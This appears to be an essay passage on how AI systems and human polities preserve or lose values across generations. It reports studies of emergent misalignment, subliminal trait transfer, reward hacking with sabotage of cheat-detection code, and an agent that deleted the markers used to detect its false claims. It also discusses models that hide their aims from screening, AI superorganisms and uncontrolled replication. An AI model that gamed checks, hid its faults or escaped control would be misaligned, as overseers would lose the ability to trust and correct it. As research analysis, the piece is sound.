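AI systems could avoid much of this. A model doesn't die, and if one instance stops, another with the same weights can replace it without a succession struggle. But the people who control AI systems die, retire and lose elections, and a dispute over who may give the instructions could split a fleet of identical instances, as the Mongol princes split their army. For example, two factions on a company's board could each hold valid passwords. An autonomous AI group would have no human ruler to lose, but it would still need a way to decide which model should replace the current one.

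### What decays in an AI system

Luxury doesn't change stored weights. Storage devices do fail, but software can detect and repair the errors. Kimi K2.6, the example model from the last section, takes up about 500 gigabytes, or 4 trillion bits. Suppose each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between two inspections. A single copy would pick up about 4 million errors. With three copies and a majority vote on each bit, about 12 errors would remain. With five copies, the chance of even one error remaining would be about 1 in 25,000.

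These figures hold only if the copies fail independently. An attacker or a software fault that changed all five copies in the same way would defeat the vote. Keeping the copies in different places, under different people's control, would make this harder.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the intellectual work people do. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that, with such error correction, AGI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed specification of almost any set of values perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursued those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. The AI systems running an institution could check their decisions against the stored original. Human institutions use constitutions and scriptures for this purpose, but each generation interprets them under the influence of its own times.

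The argument is about what an institution could do if it had enough power to defend itself. In a competitive world, rivals could destroy or outgrow the institution, however well it preserved its values. Perfect preservation would work equally well for peaceful and expansionist values. But the decay Ibn Khaldun described struck groups that had just won territory, so a world without it would help expansionists more than it helped groups that stayed at home.

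In Turchin's model, this amounts to setting δ, the rate at which cohesion decays in the interior, to zero. An empire could then grow without losing cohesion in its safe regions, and only distance would limit its power. Distance would also matter less for AI systems linked by fast networks, which would have a large h. The large empires in the simulation were unstable because their cohesion fell, so without that decline they might stay both large and stable. However, the model leaves out coalitions, which could still stop the largest empire.

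A running agent's behaviour can change even if its weights don't, because it also depends on the agent's context, the text it has read and written so far. A long record of compromises or setbacks in that context could make the agent follow its original instructions less closely.

Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested whether AI agents kept to their goals in a simulated stock market. They gave each agent a goal in its starting instructions and then exposed it to pressure from competing goals. Every model drifted to some degree. The best one, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift was associated with a tendency to continue patterns in the text, which grew as the context got longer.

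At the 35 tokens per second assumed in the last section, an agent would write 100,000 tokens in about 48 minutes, so the result covers a short working session with a model that is long out of date. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon et al., 2026) tested newer models in the same simulated market. They mostly stuck to their goals under direct pressure. But when a model took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, with that agent's record in its context, it often drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

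This is a little like the second generation at Ibn Khaldun's court. An heir may be as able as his father but learn his habits from courtiers, and an AI instance with perfectly copied weights can pick up bad habits from the records it receives. Agents that keep notes between sessions or share a common memory could pass on drift in the same way. However, the experimenters had introduced a competing goal, so the results don't show how often agents drift in ordinary work. The results also don't suggest that agents drift towards expansion in particular. An expansionist agent surrounded by records of cautious behaviour might become more cautious.

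Drift in context is also easier to undo than decline in a dynasty. An operator can delete the notes and restart the agent from a saved state, but a sultan could not give his grandson the toughness that the dynasty's founders got from desert life. Changes from further training last longer because they alter the model's weights. People can still go back to the original weights, but they then lose whatever the training added.

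### The cost of never changing

A system that preserved itself perfectly could still fail if its surroundings changed. Noahpinion (2014), an economics blog, gives the example of China's Qing dynasty, which was very good at subduing southern China while conquering the horse nomads of Central Asia. These skills were of little help against industrial powers that arrived by sea.

*The mortality of companies* describes the idea that firms get more efficient with age by specialising, which leaves them more exposed to new kinds of shock. Business researchers call this a liability of obsolescence. Firms may also accumulate rules that make them less agile, which is closer to Ibn Khaldun's decay. Exact copying could keep AI systems from accumulating such rules, but make them more vulnerable to new kinds of shock.

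Competition may explain why long-lived empires were no safer than new ones. Ciliberti mentions the "Red Queen" effect from biology, in which every species has to keep adapting to hold its position because its rivals are adapting too. If this also applied to empires, experience would have given them no lasting protection. AI models face a faster version of this problem. A lineage that stayed the same would be competing against better models within months, and its information about the world would be out of date even sooner.

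One of the researchers behind the ageing study told the University of Exeter that some societies had survived crises and lived much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process". An AI group could try to improve its skills without changing its aims, which *AGI and Lock-in* treats as feasible for sufficiently advanced systems. With present methods, making a more capable model requires training, which can also change the model's values. An expansionist group that froze its models to protect its aims would soon be weaker than its rivals. If it kept training them, it could end up with capable successors that no longer had expansion as a goal.

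## From one AI model to the next: how values are inherited

An AI lineage that can lose its goals in retraining has a problem that successful companies share. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern asked why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Companies differ widely in efficiency, and bankruptcy removes many of the worst. If the survivors could copy themselves, every firm might by now descend from one superb company of 50 years ago. Gwern answers that companies vary and undergo selection but can't replicate. A bacterium divides into two near-identical cells, but a company's new subsidiary may have none of its parent's strengths, because those lay in people who stayed behind.

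*What fully automated firms will look like* quotes this passage and argues that AI firms would escape the problem. The skills and habits that Gwern had in mind would be stored in files, so they could be copied. Nobody can hire a hundred Elon Musks and give each $100 million and a different industry, but an investor could do this with copies of an AI entrepreneur. The new firms would still lack the parent firm's customers, licences and supply contracts, and clones in the same industry would mostly take business from one another.

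### How polities pass on their values

Like companies, polities struggled to copy their institutions reliably. Spartans founded the colony of Taras in southern Italy around 700 BCE, but it grew into a rich trading city and became a democracy in the fifth century. Conquest wasn't a reliable way to copy institutions either. The Manchus who conquered China in the seventeenth century governed it largely through Chinese officials and examinations. States could also imitate others without conquest, as Japan did when it remodelled its army on Prussian lines in the 1880s, but imitators took only the parts they wanted.

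Gwern doubts that selection among whole cultures achieves much. Cultures rarely go extinct, and each "generation" lasts for centuries, during which fashions, neighbours and new technologies keep changing what people believe. What selection there is mostly removes new errors. Feedback is also poor. A bankruptcy, for example, shows only that a company's millions of decisions added up to failure. Gwern expects farming methods to improve under such conditions, since harvests are frequent and matter a great deal, but not traditional medicine, since patients often recover or die whatever the healer does. Attitudes to conquest seem closer to medicine, because when a kingdom falls, its neighbours can't easily tell whether the cause was its taste for conquest, its taxes or a run of bad harvests.

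In *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), the geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman gave the standard account of how culture passes between people. Vertical transmission runs from parents to children, and horizontal transmission runs between members of the same generation. In oblique transmission, people learn from older people who aren't their parents, such as teachers and priests. *The Selfish Machine* notes that natural selection in its purest form is strictly vertical, so lines of descent branch like a tree. The more people or firms borrow from one another, the more tangled the branches become.

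Parents pass on their political values to their children fairly weakly. *The Transmission of Political Values from Parent to Child* (Jennings and Niemi, 1968) compared American high-school seniors with their parents. The rank correlation between their answers, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship, was 0.47 for party loyalty. It was lower for opinions on particular issues, at 0.34 on the government's role in integrating schools, 0.29 on prayer in schools, and only 0.13 on whether an elected communist should be allowed to take office. Approval of conquest is an opinion on a particular issue, so the lower figures may be the better guide to how strongly parents pass it on.

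Broad identities pass on more reliably. According to the Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. parents pass along their religion and politics to their children* (2023), 81% of Republican or Republican-leaning parents had teenagers who leaned the same way, as did 89% of Democratic parents. Among Protestant parents, 82% had teenagers who were also Protestant. These teenagers were 13 to 17 and mostly still lived at home, so some will have changed their minds since.

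A state can keep a value that families pass on badly, because its schools and armies teach everyone's children at once. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman pointed out that when one person teaches many, a group becomes more uniform and can also change very quickly. A king who replaced the schoolbooks could change a generation's outlook, but he had to wait for the children to grow up. An AI developer that replaces one model with another changes the behaviour of millions of instances the same day.

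### Exact copies and loose successors

Instances of one model have the same weights, so inheritance between them is perfect. But selection needs variation, and the instances differ only in what they have read and written so far. If every copy has the same mild interest in growth, competition between the copies will not make the weights more expansionist, because competition can only favour this model over another.

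In living things, variation starts with copying errors. *The Selfish Machine* puts the error rate of DNA replication at about one in 100,000 nucleotides before cells repair most of the damage, and complains that predictions about AI evolution rarely say where the mutations will come from. Since software can correct nearly all copying errors in weights, the answer at present is that they come from training. Developers have several ways of making a new model out of old ones:

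- They can train a model from scratch on new data, which now includes a great deal of text that earlier models wrote and that people wrote about them.
- Fine-tuning starts from an exact copy of an existing model and adjusts its weights with further training on a smaller set of examples.
- Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", which may belong to a competitor.
- Merging combines the weights of several models, usually ones fine-tuned from the same base. Armstrong, in *Model Evolution by Natural Selection*, gives the example of merging a variant that is good at mathematics with one that is good at coding to get a model that can do both.

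After each of these steps, developers test the results, discard some, and choose what to release. Values can therefore change between versions by design, by accident, or because the developer picked a model for an unrelated quality.

Distillation and merging let traits cross between lineages, which Beren Millidge compares to the way bacteria swap genes. *The Selfish Machine* argues that natural selection weakens as this sharing blurs the lines of descent. This is right for whole models but less clearly so for single traits. When bacteria share a gene for antibiotic resistance, selection favours the gene in whichever strain receives it. bturtel argues similarly in *Darwin’s LLMs* that a trait or a pattern of weights is what replicates in AI, and the model only carries it. An expansionist trait could spread this way even after the model in which it arose was no longer used.

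### Small changes with large effects

In 2025, *Emergent Misalignment*, by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues, showed how far a model's values can shift by accident. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help and the reply contained insecure code with no warning. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Some answers praised the idea of AI enslaving humans, and others gave dangerous advice.

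Models fine-tuned on secure code behaved normally, and so did models fine-tuned on insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. A plausible explanation is that the training strengthened a general tendency to harm users, since that was the simplest way to fit examples of an assistant sabotaging the user.

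Later experiments made the effect stronger and easier to study. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Some gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and even a model with half a billion parameters was affected. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) examined a more realistic case. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating worked. After learning to cheat, the model also behaved badly in other situations, and when asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

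A mutation in one gene rarely alters an animal's whole character, but a few thousand training examples on a narrow subject could turn a helpful model into one that sometimes talked about ruling people. A developer that notices such damage can easily repair it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers restored a model to normal with a few hundred harmless examples. Most of the damaged models also gave answers that any reader would find alarming, so a developer would be unlikely to release them.

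These results weaken the assumption that a successor trained for a narrow new skill will otherwise keep its predecessor's values. They don't show that training usually pushes models towards expansion, because the researchers had chosen harmful training examples, and the answers about enslaving humans came alongside many other kinds of bad advice.

### Traits that pass through a filter

Developers often use an existing model to write training data for the next one, then filter out anything they don't want the new model to learn. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues tested whether this filtering is enough.

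Researchers instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything except numbers in the right format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, though the lists mentioned no animals. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instructions showed no such change.

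Teachers also passed on harmful traits. Students of a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code gave misaligned answers in up to about a tenth of cases, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the training lists.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and the teacher's special training moves its weights by a small amount Δ_T. On any input, the teacher's output then shifts by roughly JΔ_T, where the matrix J records how the output responds to each weight. Training the student to imitate that output moves its weights in the direction

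Δ_S ∝ JᵀJΔ_T.

To see whether the student moves towards the teacher, take the product of the two changes:

Δ_T · Δ_S ∝ |JΔ_T|² ≥ 0.

A small step of imitation moves the student toward the teacher by an amount proportional to a square, which can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the training data is about. Lists of numbers can pass on a love of owls because the weight changes that made the teacher love owls also slightly changed the numbers it produces. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs respond differently to weight changes, and the argument fails.

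Models therefore inherit traits more faithfully from their own lineage, and less faithfully from unrelated ones, than the training data would suggest. An unwanted trait in one version could reach the next through data that had passed every check. For polities, the nearest comparison is a child who picks up a parent's prejudice from arithmetic lessons. A competitor that trained its own model on the same data would probably not pick up the trait this way, though its model could still learn anything the text openly expressed.

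A developer can reduce the risk by generating data with a model that has a different base from the student's, or by testing the student's behaviour directly as well as reading the data. Both measures depend on someone suspecting a problem.

### Agents selected over generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes put language-model agents through repeated rounds of selection. The agents played a game in which each could give some of its resources to another, which received twice the amount. Giving left the donor with less, but a population that gave generously grew richer. Donors could see how their partners had behaved earlier, so generosity could earn a good reputation.

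Each population had 12 agents and ran for ten generations. At the end of a generation, the richer half survived and new agents replaced the rest. The newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own, so inheritance was oblique and happened through text, without any change to the weights.

Populations based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, even though selection on individual wealth could have favored misers. They ended up much richer than populations based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and those based on GPT-4o did worst. Claude agents did even better when they could spend some of their own wealth to punish others. Results also varied between runs of the same model, depending partly on the strategies in the first generation.

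*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) entered models in evolutionary tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying its partner but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Strategies that scored well took a larger share of the next round. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against hostile ones. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which hurt their results badly in hostile populations. Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to forgive.

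These models are all old now, so we can learn little about current ones from the rankings. The more durable result is that the same kind of selection rewarded generosity in some populations and ruthlessness in others. Which behavior spread depended on the rules of the game, the other players and how the starting model tended to behave. Whether an expansionist strategy spread would depend on the same things.

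The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with one coding agent. In each round, the system picked agents from an archive, had them rewrite their own code, and tested the new versions. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a set of real programming problems had risen from 20% to 50%. All the changes were to the program around the underlying language model, which stayed the same.

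In a separate test, the researchers asked the agents to stop falsely claiming that they had used software tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims. Although the researchers controlled which agents reproduced, they would have bred from this one if they had not inspected the code. Selection favors whatever the test measures, which may differ somewhat from what the selector wants.

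### Hendrycks's argument and the reply from dogs

Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between states may weaken safety measures until natural selection largely determines which AIs survive. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, by which he means that agents pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

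He describes how this might happen. Companies delegate more and more to AI because it is cheap and reliable, and they stop checking work that has been right for months. An agent ordered never to get caught breaking the law has more options than one ordered never to break it, so its owner tends to earn more and other firms copy the agent. Agents that persuade people not to switch them off, or that make themselves essential to a power grid, last longer. AIs then start to design their successors, and human intentions matter less with each generation.

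Altruism evolves in nature mostly among relatives or between animals that can return favours. Hendrycks thinks these mechanisms would do little to make AIs altruistic towards humans, because humans are not related to AIs and may have nothing that a much more capable AI needs in return.

*The Selfish Machine* accepts that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions for selection but denies that selfishness follows. Breeders have selected dogs for centuries and mostly got meek, obedient animals, because dogs that bit people were unlikely to leave offspring. Similarly, buyers who want helpful AI will drop a model that deceives them. More generally, Boudry writes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

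Market competition doesn't have to undermine this. *The Selfish Machine* points out that flying became much safer while airlines competed hard for passengers. Regulators set standards, and passengers avoided carriers that seemed dangerous. Security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, contrary to what many critics expected. But a plane crash is very visible, and an airline's customers are on the plane. If an AI agent broke the law without getting caught, its customer would profit while someone else was harmed, so the customer would have little reason to switch.

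Breeding can also select for aggression. People bred some dogs to fight, and *The Selfish Machine* says that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army that chose the most lethal AI systems would be breeding them, as would a firm that chose the most polite ones. This may be the largest gap in the reassuring argument about expansionist values, since states have often wanted to expand and could select AI for that. The resulting systems might still value conquest only as a means of obeying orders, as a soldier can fight well without wanting more territory.

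### Can breeders see what they are breeding?

The biologists who warn about evolving AI accept the comparison with breeding, but they expect that selecting AI for cognitive ability will weaken the breeders' control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, contrasts this with farm animals, which people bred for traits that didn't make them harder to control. It adds that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for ways of escaping that control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

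A made-up example shows both the strength and the limits of this point. Suppose a developer screens 1,000 expansionist models, of which 990 reveal their aims under testing and ten usually conceal them. Each round of screening removes 90% of the open models and 10% of the concealed ones. After three rounds, about one open and seven concealed models remain. The concealed models have gone from 1% of the expansionists to nearly 90%, as the biologists would predict, but the total number of expansionists has fallen from 1,000 to about eight. Such screening becomes dangerous if the developer treats the survivors as safe and builds the next generation from them.

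Müller and colleagues also argue that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. If a model does something catastrophic once in a million uses, 100,000 tests will miss it about 90% of the time, and 30 million uses will produce about 30 catastrophes. Boudry replies that dog breeders have always selected for behaviour without knowing anything about genes. That is a fair answer to the claim that breeding requires understanding, but a developer's rare mistake could be repeated in millions of instances rather than in one dog.

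The dispute is mainly about deception, since an AI that understood how people were selecting it could pretend to be docile. *The Selfish Machine* calls this argument circular, because only an AI that was already selfish would have a reason to pretend, and the argument was supposed to explain where selfishness came from. The fine-tuning experiments suggest an answer to this objection. Training can produce harmful tendencies by accident, without any earlier selection for them, and selection can then act on those tendencies.

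Boudry would still deny that such a model deceives anyone in the biologist's sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring because it fools birds, whereas an AI model in use gains nothing by fooling its user. He accepts only that models imitate deceptive people. This may be true of most models today. But selection doesn't require a wish to survive, and moths have none. If models that hide their faults pass more tests and developers build the next version from them, hiding faults affects which models have successors.

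### From breeding to natural selection

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) lists developments that could turn breeding into uncontrolled evolution, such as automated searches for better prompts and models, agents that reward themselves, and agents that deploy themselves. None of these would be enough on its own. An automated search can run for thousands of generations on a company's servers while people still decide what gets released. A computer virus reproduces without permission but usually has no source of useful variation, so it doesn't adapt.

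For uncontrolled selection to occur, AI systems would have to make copies that no person had approved and find hardware to run them on. The copies would have to meet Lewontin's three conditions, and the population would have to survive people's attempts to remove it for long enough to adapt. Copying unchanged weights to a stolen server would meet only some of these requirements. A group of agents that fine-tuned themselves on their own records and kept the versions that stayed hidden longest would meet most of them.

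Control can also pass to AI gradually and legally. In Harris's model, AIs design their own successors while people allot the computing power, so people can still deny an AI resources but no longer choose its design. If companies then let AI systems allot computing power as well, people would no longer be selecting AIs at all, even though no AI had escaped.

Even then, natural selection might not take over. *The Selfish Machine* suggests that very intelligent AIs would plan their own evolution, since they would have no more reason than we do to leave it to chance. A single such AI could probably do this, but if many were competing, the successors they wanted might keep losing to successors that cared only about growth. As Millidge describes the worry, an AI that puts part of its effort into helping humans will expand more slowly than one that puts all of it into expansion.

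These writers agree more about what to do than about how likely any of this is. Müller and colleagues want to restrict replication, treat variants of models as genetic material, and change selection pressures so that they don't favor deception. Rana and Singh would add an "evolvability risk assessment" that examines the whole system around a model, not just its abilities. Despite his doubts, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects that domesticated AIs would have to hunt down any such agents that got loose.

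### Human and AI transmission compared

The Price equation, which splits a change into selection and transmission, can put these kinds of inheritance side by side. Suppose a fraction k of the successors of expansionists keep the trait, and a fraction u of everyone else's successors pick it up. The change in the expansionists' share, z̄, is then

Δz̄ = (k − u) Cov(w, z) + [u − (1 − k + u) z̄].

The difference k − u measures heritability. It is 1 for exact copies, and a lower value reduces the effect of selection in every generation. The bracketed term pulls the share towards a fixed level, u/(1 − k + u), regardless of relative growth rates.

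In the table, the figures for families are rounded from Pew's results on party loyalty, and they overstate how reliably families pass on a value such as approval of conquest. The figures for retrained models are assumptions. A trait is "visible" if developers can usually find it and train it out, and "hidden" if they usually can't.

| Inheritance | Keep the trait (k) | Pick it up (u) | Long-run share with no growth advantage | With 10% faster growth per generation | With twice the growth per generation |
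|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 100% | 0% | Stays where it began | Approaches 100% | Approaches 100% |
| Families | 80% | 10% | 33% | 39% | 65% |
| Retrained models, visible trait | 20% | 5% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Retrained models, hidden trait | 90% | 1% | 9% | 23% | 80% |

If values were copied exactly, a type with a 10% advantage would grow from a third of the population to 99% in 56 generations. In families, where copying is inexact, the same advantage raises its share from 33% to 39%, where it stays. Human inheritance was inexact enough to weaken selection for expansion even where conquerors did well, unless schools, armies or churches kept teaching people to value expansion.

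Retraining can be a stronger check on a trait's spread than families were, or a much weaker one, depending on whether developers can see the trait. If they can, even a lineage that doubles its relative numbers with every version gains almost nothing from doing so. If they can't, the trait reaches 80%, passing half with the fifth version. Millidge estimates that training a successor now takes three to six months, so the trait could pass half in 15 to 30 months. Hendrycks imagines AIs changing themselves hundreds of times an hour, but at present only prompts, notes and surrounding code can change nearly that fast.

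In the table, u arises by accident. But a government that wanted an expansionist AI could train the trait into every model it used, which would bring u close to 100% in a single version. Kings also tried to teach their subjects to value conquest, but this took a generation and failed with many of the children.

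## Shulman's superorganisms: many copies with one set of aims

Retraining can change an AI lineage's values from one model to the next, but copies of a single model start out identical. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) worked out what a group could do if all its members began in the same state of mind. He wrote about brain emulations, which nobody has built yet. These programs would imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the argument to intelligent programs in general.

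Shulman used "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's aims. He compared such groups to social insects and the cells of a body.

### Save, copy, delete

An employer would save an emulation's state regularly and identify the saved state that worked best, perhaps one from early morning after a good night's sleep. Whenever a short task came up, the employer would start a copy from that state, let it finish the task, and delete it to free the hardware for the next copy. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour, because people are often tired, bored or distracted. For a longer job, a copy would first learn what the job required, and the employer would then save its new state and start more copies from that.

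The same procedure could produce loyal workers. Every copy starts with the motives of the saved state, so testers could study that one state exhaustively. For example, they could offer bribes to a thousand copies and watch the software as each one decided. A copy's motives might change over years of work, so the group would delete each copy after a short period and start another from the tested state.

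Shulman imagined billions of such copies staffing an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, with perhaps one copy for every other resident. They could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny equally well. Rival groups could also form joint teams of copies to inspect each other for treaty violations.

Emulated people might object to deletion. Shulman replied that some people already hold views that would let them accept it. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that you survive if a machine destroys your body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Employers could choose to emulate people with such views. This obstacle hardly arises with today's models, since developers routinely start and stop instances without asking for their consent.

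Resetting also seems to work on today's models, at least against drift within a session. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* linked drift to long contexts, and a fresh instance has a short one. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 rounds, then told them to pursue the opposite goal, cutting emissions. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched. A new instance would have had no record of the old goal.

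### Why competition would favour such groups

Shulman expected employers to keep adding emulations until wages fell to the cost of the hardware. Suppose an emulation earns $100 a day, and its hardware costs the same. A superorganism that gets 20% more work from that hardware can bid $110 for it and still make a profit, while any other emulation paying that price would lose $10 a day. Emulations that refused deletion couldn't get this extra work from the hardware, so they would no longer be able to afford to run.

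Shared aims would also help a group profit from its inventions. A company that trained a brilliant emulation would normally need the law to prevent unlicensed copying, but the members of a superorganism would refrain from copying themselves whenever that served the group. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them. Shulman thought superorganisms would probably predominate unless a singleton (a single decision-making body that no rival could challenge) controlled the competition.

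This argument depends on some emulations accepting deletion while others don't. Every developer today can reset and delete instances freely, so selection can't favour one AI lineage over another on this basis. The advantage is over human organisations, whose members mind dying.

The argument also doesn't imply that superorganisms would want to expand. Members would sacrifice themselves for whatever aims they shared, and those aims might be modest. But Shulman worried that fierce competition would push groups to modify their software to raise output, at the risk of changing their values. This concern applies more strongly to today's developers than to emulations, because developers replace their models every few months.

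### A war that kills 90% of the winning side

Shulman gives the example of two rival powers with weapons of mass destruction. If either strikes first, it destroys the other completely, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's inhabitants.

A self-interested inhabitant has one chance in ten of surviving the war, so the strike would be worth it to her only if victory made the rest of her life ten times as good. She and her neighbours would refuse. Shulman argued that for a superorganism, losing 90% of its members would be no worse than everyday deletion, because it could replace them as it built new hardware from the spoils of war.

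The group loses the time it takes to grow from 10% back to full strength, which is about 3.3 doublings. Franklin's colonists, who doubled every 25 years, would have needed 83 years. A group of AIs growing 3.4-fold a year, the rate at which the world's capacity to run AI models was growing in 2026, would need just under two years. Shulman thought an economy of emulations might double in weeks. At three weeks per doubling, the group would recover in ten weeks.

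A threat to kill most of an enemy's population might therefore not deter such a group. A threat to its hardware still could, and the example assumes a lot about what each side's strikes would destroy. If the first strike completely destroys the rival, the group may capture little that it can build with. If retaliation destroys the machines running the copies, it will probably also hit power stations and chip factories, which the group needs to grow 3.4-fold a year. If retaliation only erases running copies, the group loses almost nothing unless the defender can also erase its stored files.

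The example also has only two powers. Suppose the attacker and its victim each hold 40% of the world's computing power and a third power holds 20%. After the war the attacker has 4% and the third power is five times its size, an outcome that even a group indifferent to casualties would have reason to avoid.

Whether the gamble is worthwhile depends on the group's values. Suppose the two powers each hold half the world's resources, and retaliation might destroy the attacker for good. Ignoring the delay, a group that values resources in proportion to their amount doubles what it has if it wins, so it will strike if the chance of destruction is below 50%. A group that could use the other half to achieve only 10% more of its aims will strike only if the chance is below about 9%. Casualties restrained both kinds of group, so removing that deterrent increases the willingness to attack most in the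 first, expansionist kind.

None of this applies yet to states that use AI. A government could send AI-controlled weapons to fight instead of soldiers, but retaliation against its cities would still kill people. The example applies only if the population is largely software or the leaders don't care about their citizens.

### Armies that cannot refuse

History has had plenty of such leaders, but one check on them was that soldiers could refuse orders likely to get them killed. In 1917, after years of slaughter, soldiers in many French divisions refused to make further attacks. An army of AIs copied from a tested version would probably obey, and a conqueror would also have less reason to fear his generals.

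But copies with the same loyalties may all rebel at once. Suppose a ruler has 100 human commanders, each with an independent 1% chance of rebelling in a given year. There is a 63% chance that at least one will rebel that year, but the ruler will usually have almost all the others to put the revolt down. If the commanders are copies of one model, with a 1% chance each year that some order or situation turns them against him, most years will pass without a revolt, but when one comes he may lose all 100. An enemy could also turn all the copies against him by secretly altering the saved state before they are made.

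Copying would therefore replace frequent small revolts with rare total ones. That would help an expansionist power grow, because a ruler busy suppressing revolts has little time for conquest, but any sudden collapse would be more likely to be complete.

### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, who had been writing about emulations since 1994, thought Shulman greatly overstated how far they would unite. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observed that successful systems enforce shared values mainly on small scales. The parts of one brain share more values than the members of a species do, and a firm is more united than a nation. If shared values were easy to enforce and very useful, we should see more of them in large groups. He concluded that emulations would at most form somewhat larger organisations than people do, not a single one covering civilisation.

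Families, firms and nations may be poor guides to how copies would behave, because their members differ from the start. A human body is a better comparison. Its trillions of cells carry nearly the same genes, and Gwern points out that only a handful turn cancerous over decades. This suggests that differences between members limit unity more than numbers do, which favours Shulman. But bodies stop growing, and Shulman's argument doesn't show how large a superorganism would become. Hanson was therefore right to resist the inference from very large groups to a single one.

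Hanson also doubted that a mind's values are like a small file that a group can store once and give to every part. Parts of a large system may change their values as they adapt to local conditions, and finding and correcting those changes could take a lot of resources. The fine-tuning experiments support this doubt, since developers can't yet be sure that a model's values will stay fixed when they give it a new skill.

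His one concession was that copies of one highly trained emulation will find it easier to agree on values where they do a whole range of jobs. Today's general-purpose models write code, draft contracts and answer customers, so this may apply to a large part of the economy. But an instance takes much of its aim from its instructions, and instances of the same model work for rival firms every day. An emulation would bring its own loyalties to a job, whereas copies of today's models also need someone to give them all the same goal.

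### What deletion throws away

Shulman's procedure loses some of what the copies learn. Suppose one copy spends a year on tax law and another on bridge design. Hanson saw no easy way to merge their minds into one that knew both subjects. If the group deletes them and keeps a single all-round state, that state may be worse at each job than a specialist, and the group will innovate less.

A similar loss occurs with immunity. A person becomes immune to many diseases during her life, but she passes on little of that immunity, and her children have to acquire their own.

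Hanson's point was strong for emulations, since nobody knows how to combine two people's memories. It is weaker for AI models, because an instance can write down what it has learned for any other instance to read. Developers can also merge specialised variants, or train the next model on the work of many copies. But notes leave out a lot, and merging doesn't reliably keep everything each variant could do.

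Keeping what copies have learned also weakens the protection that deletion gave. The copies' records could pass on drift, as in the tests by Menon and colleagues, or hidden traits, which spread most easily within a single lineage. A superorganism would have to balance deleting what its copies learned, which keeps its values stable, against absorbing it, which risks changing them gradually. Competition would push it towards absorbing more.

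### Do copies work well together?

Two people can want the same thing and still get in each other's way. Hanson made this point about emulations, and Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to it in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave the same work to a single AI agent and to a team of agents running on the same model.

Their ten consulting tasks drew on real enforcement cases. In one, a regional bank wanted higher profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. Agents in the team had roles such as research director, cost analyst or web-search intern, and emailed each other. Two other tasks had teams write software. The researchers scored each result for business value and for how well it followed ethical guidelines.

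With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. Human judges who read 74 of the consulting proposals gave the teams an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents. Agents with narrow jobs tended to overlook ethical problems that a single agent, seeing the whole task, would have noticed. When one agent raised concerns, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it.

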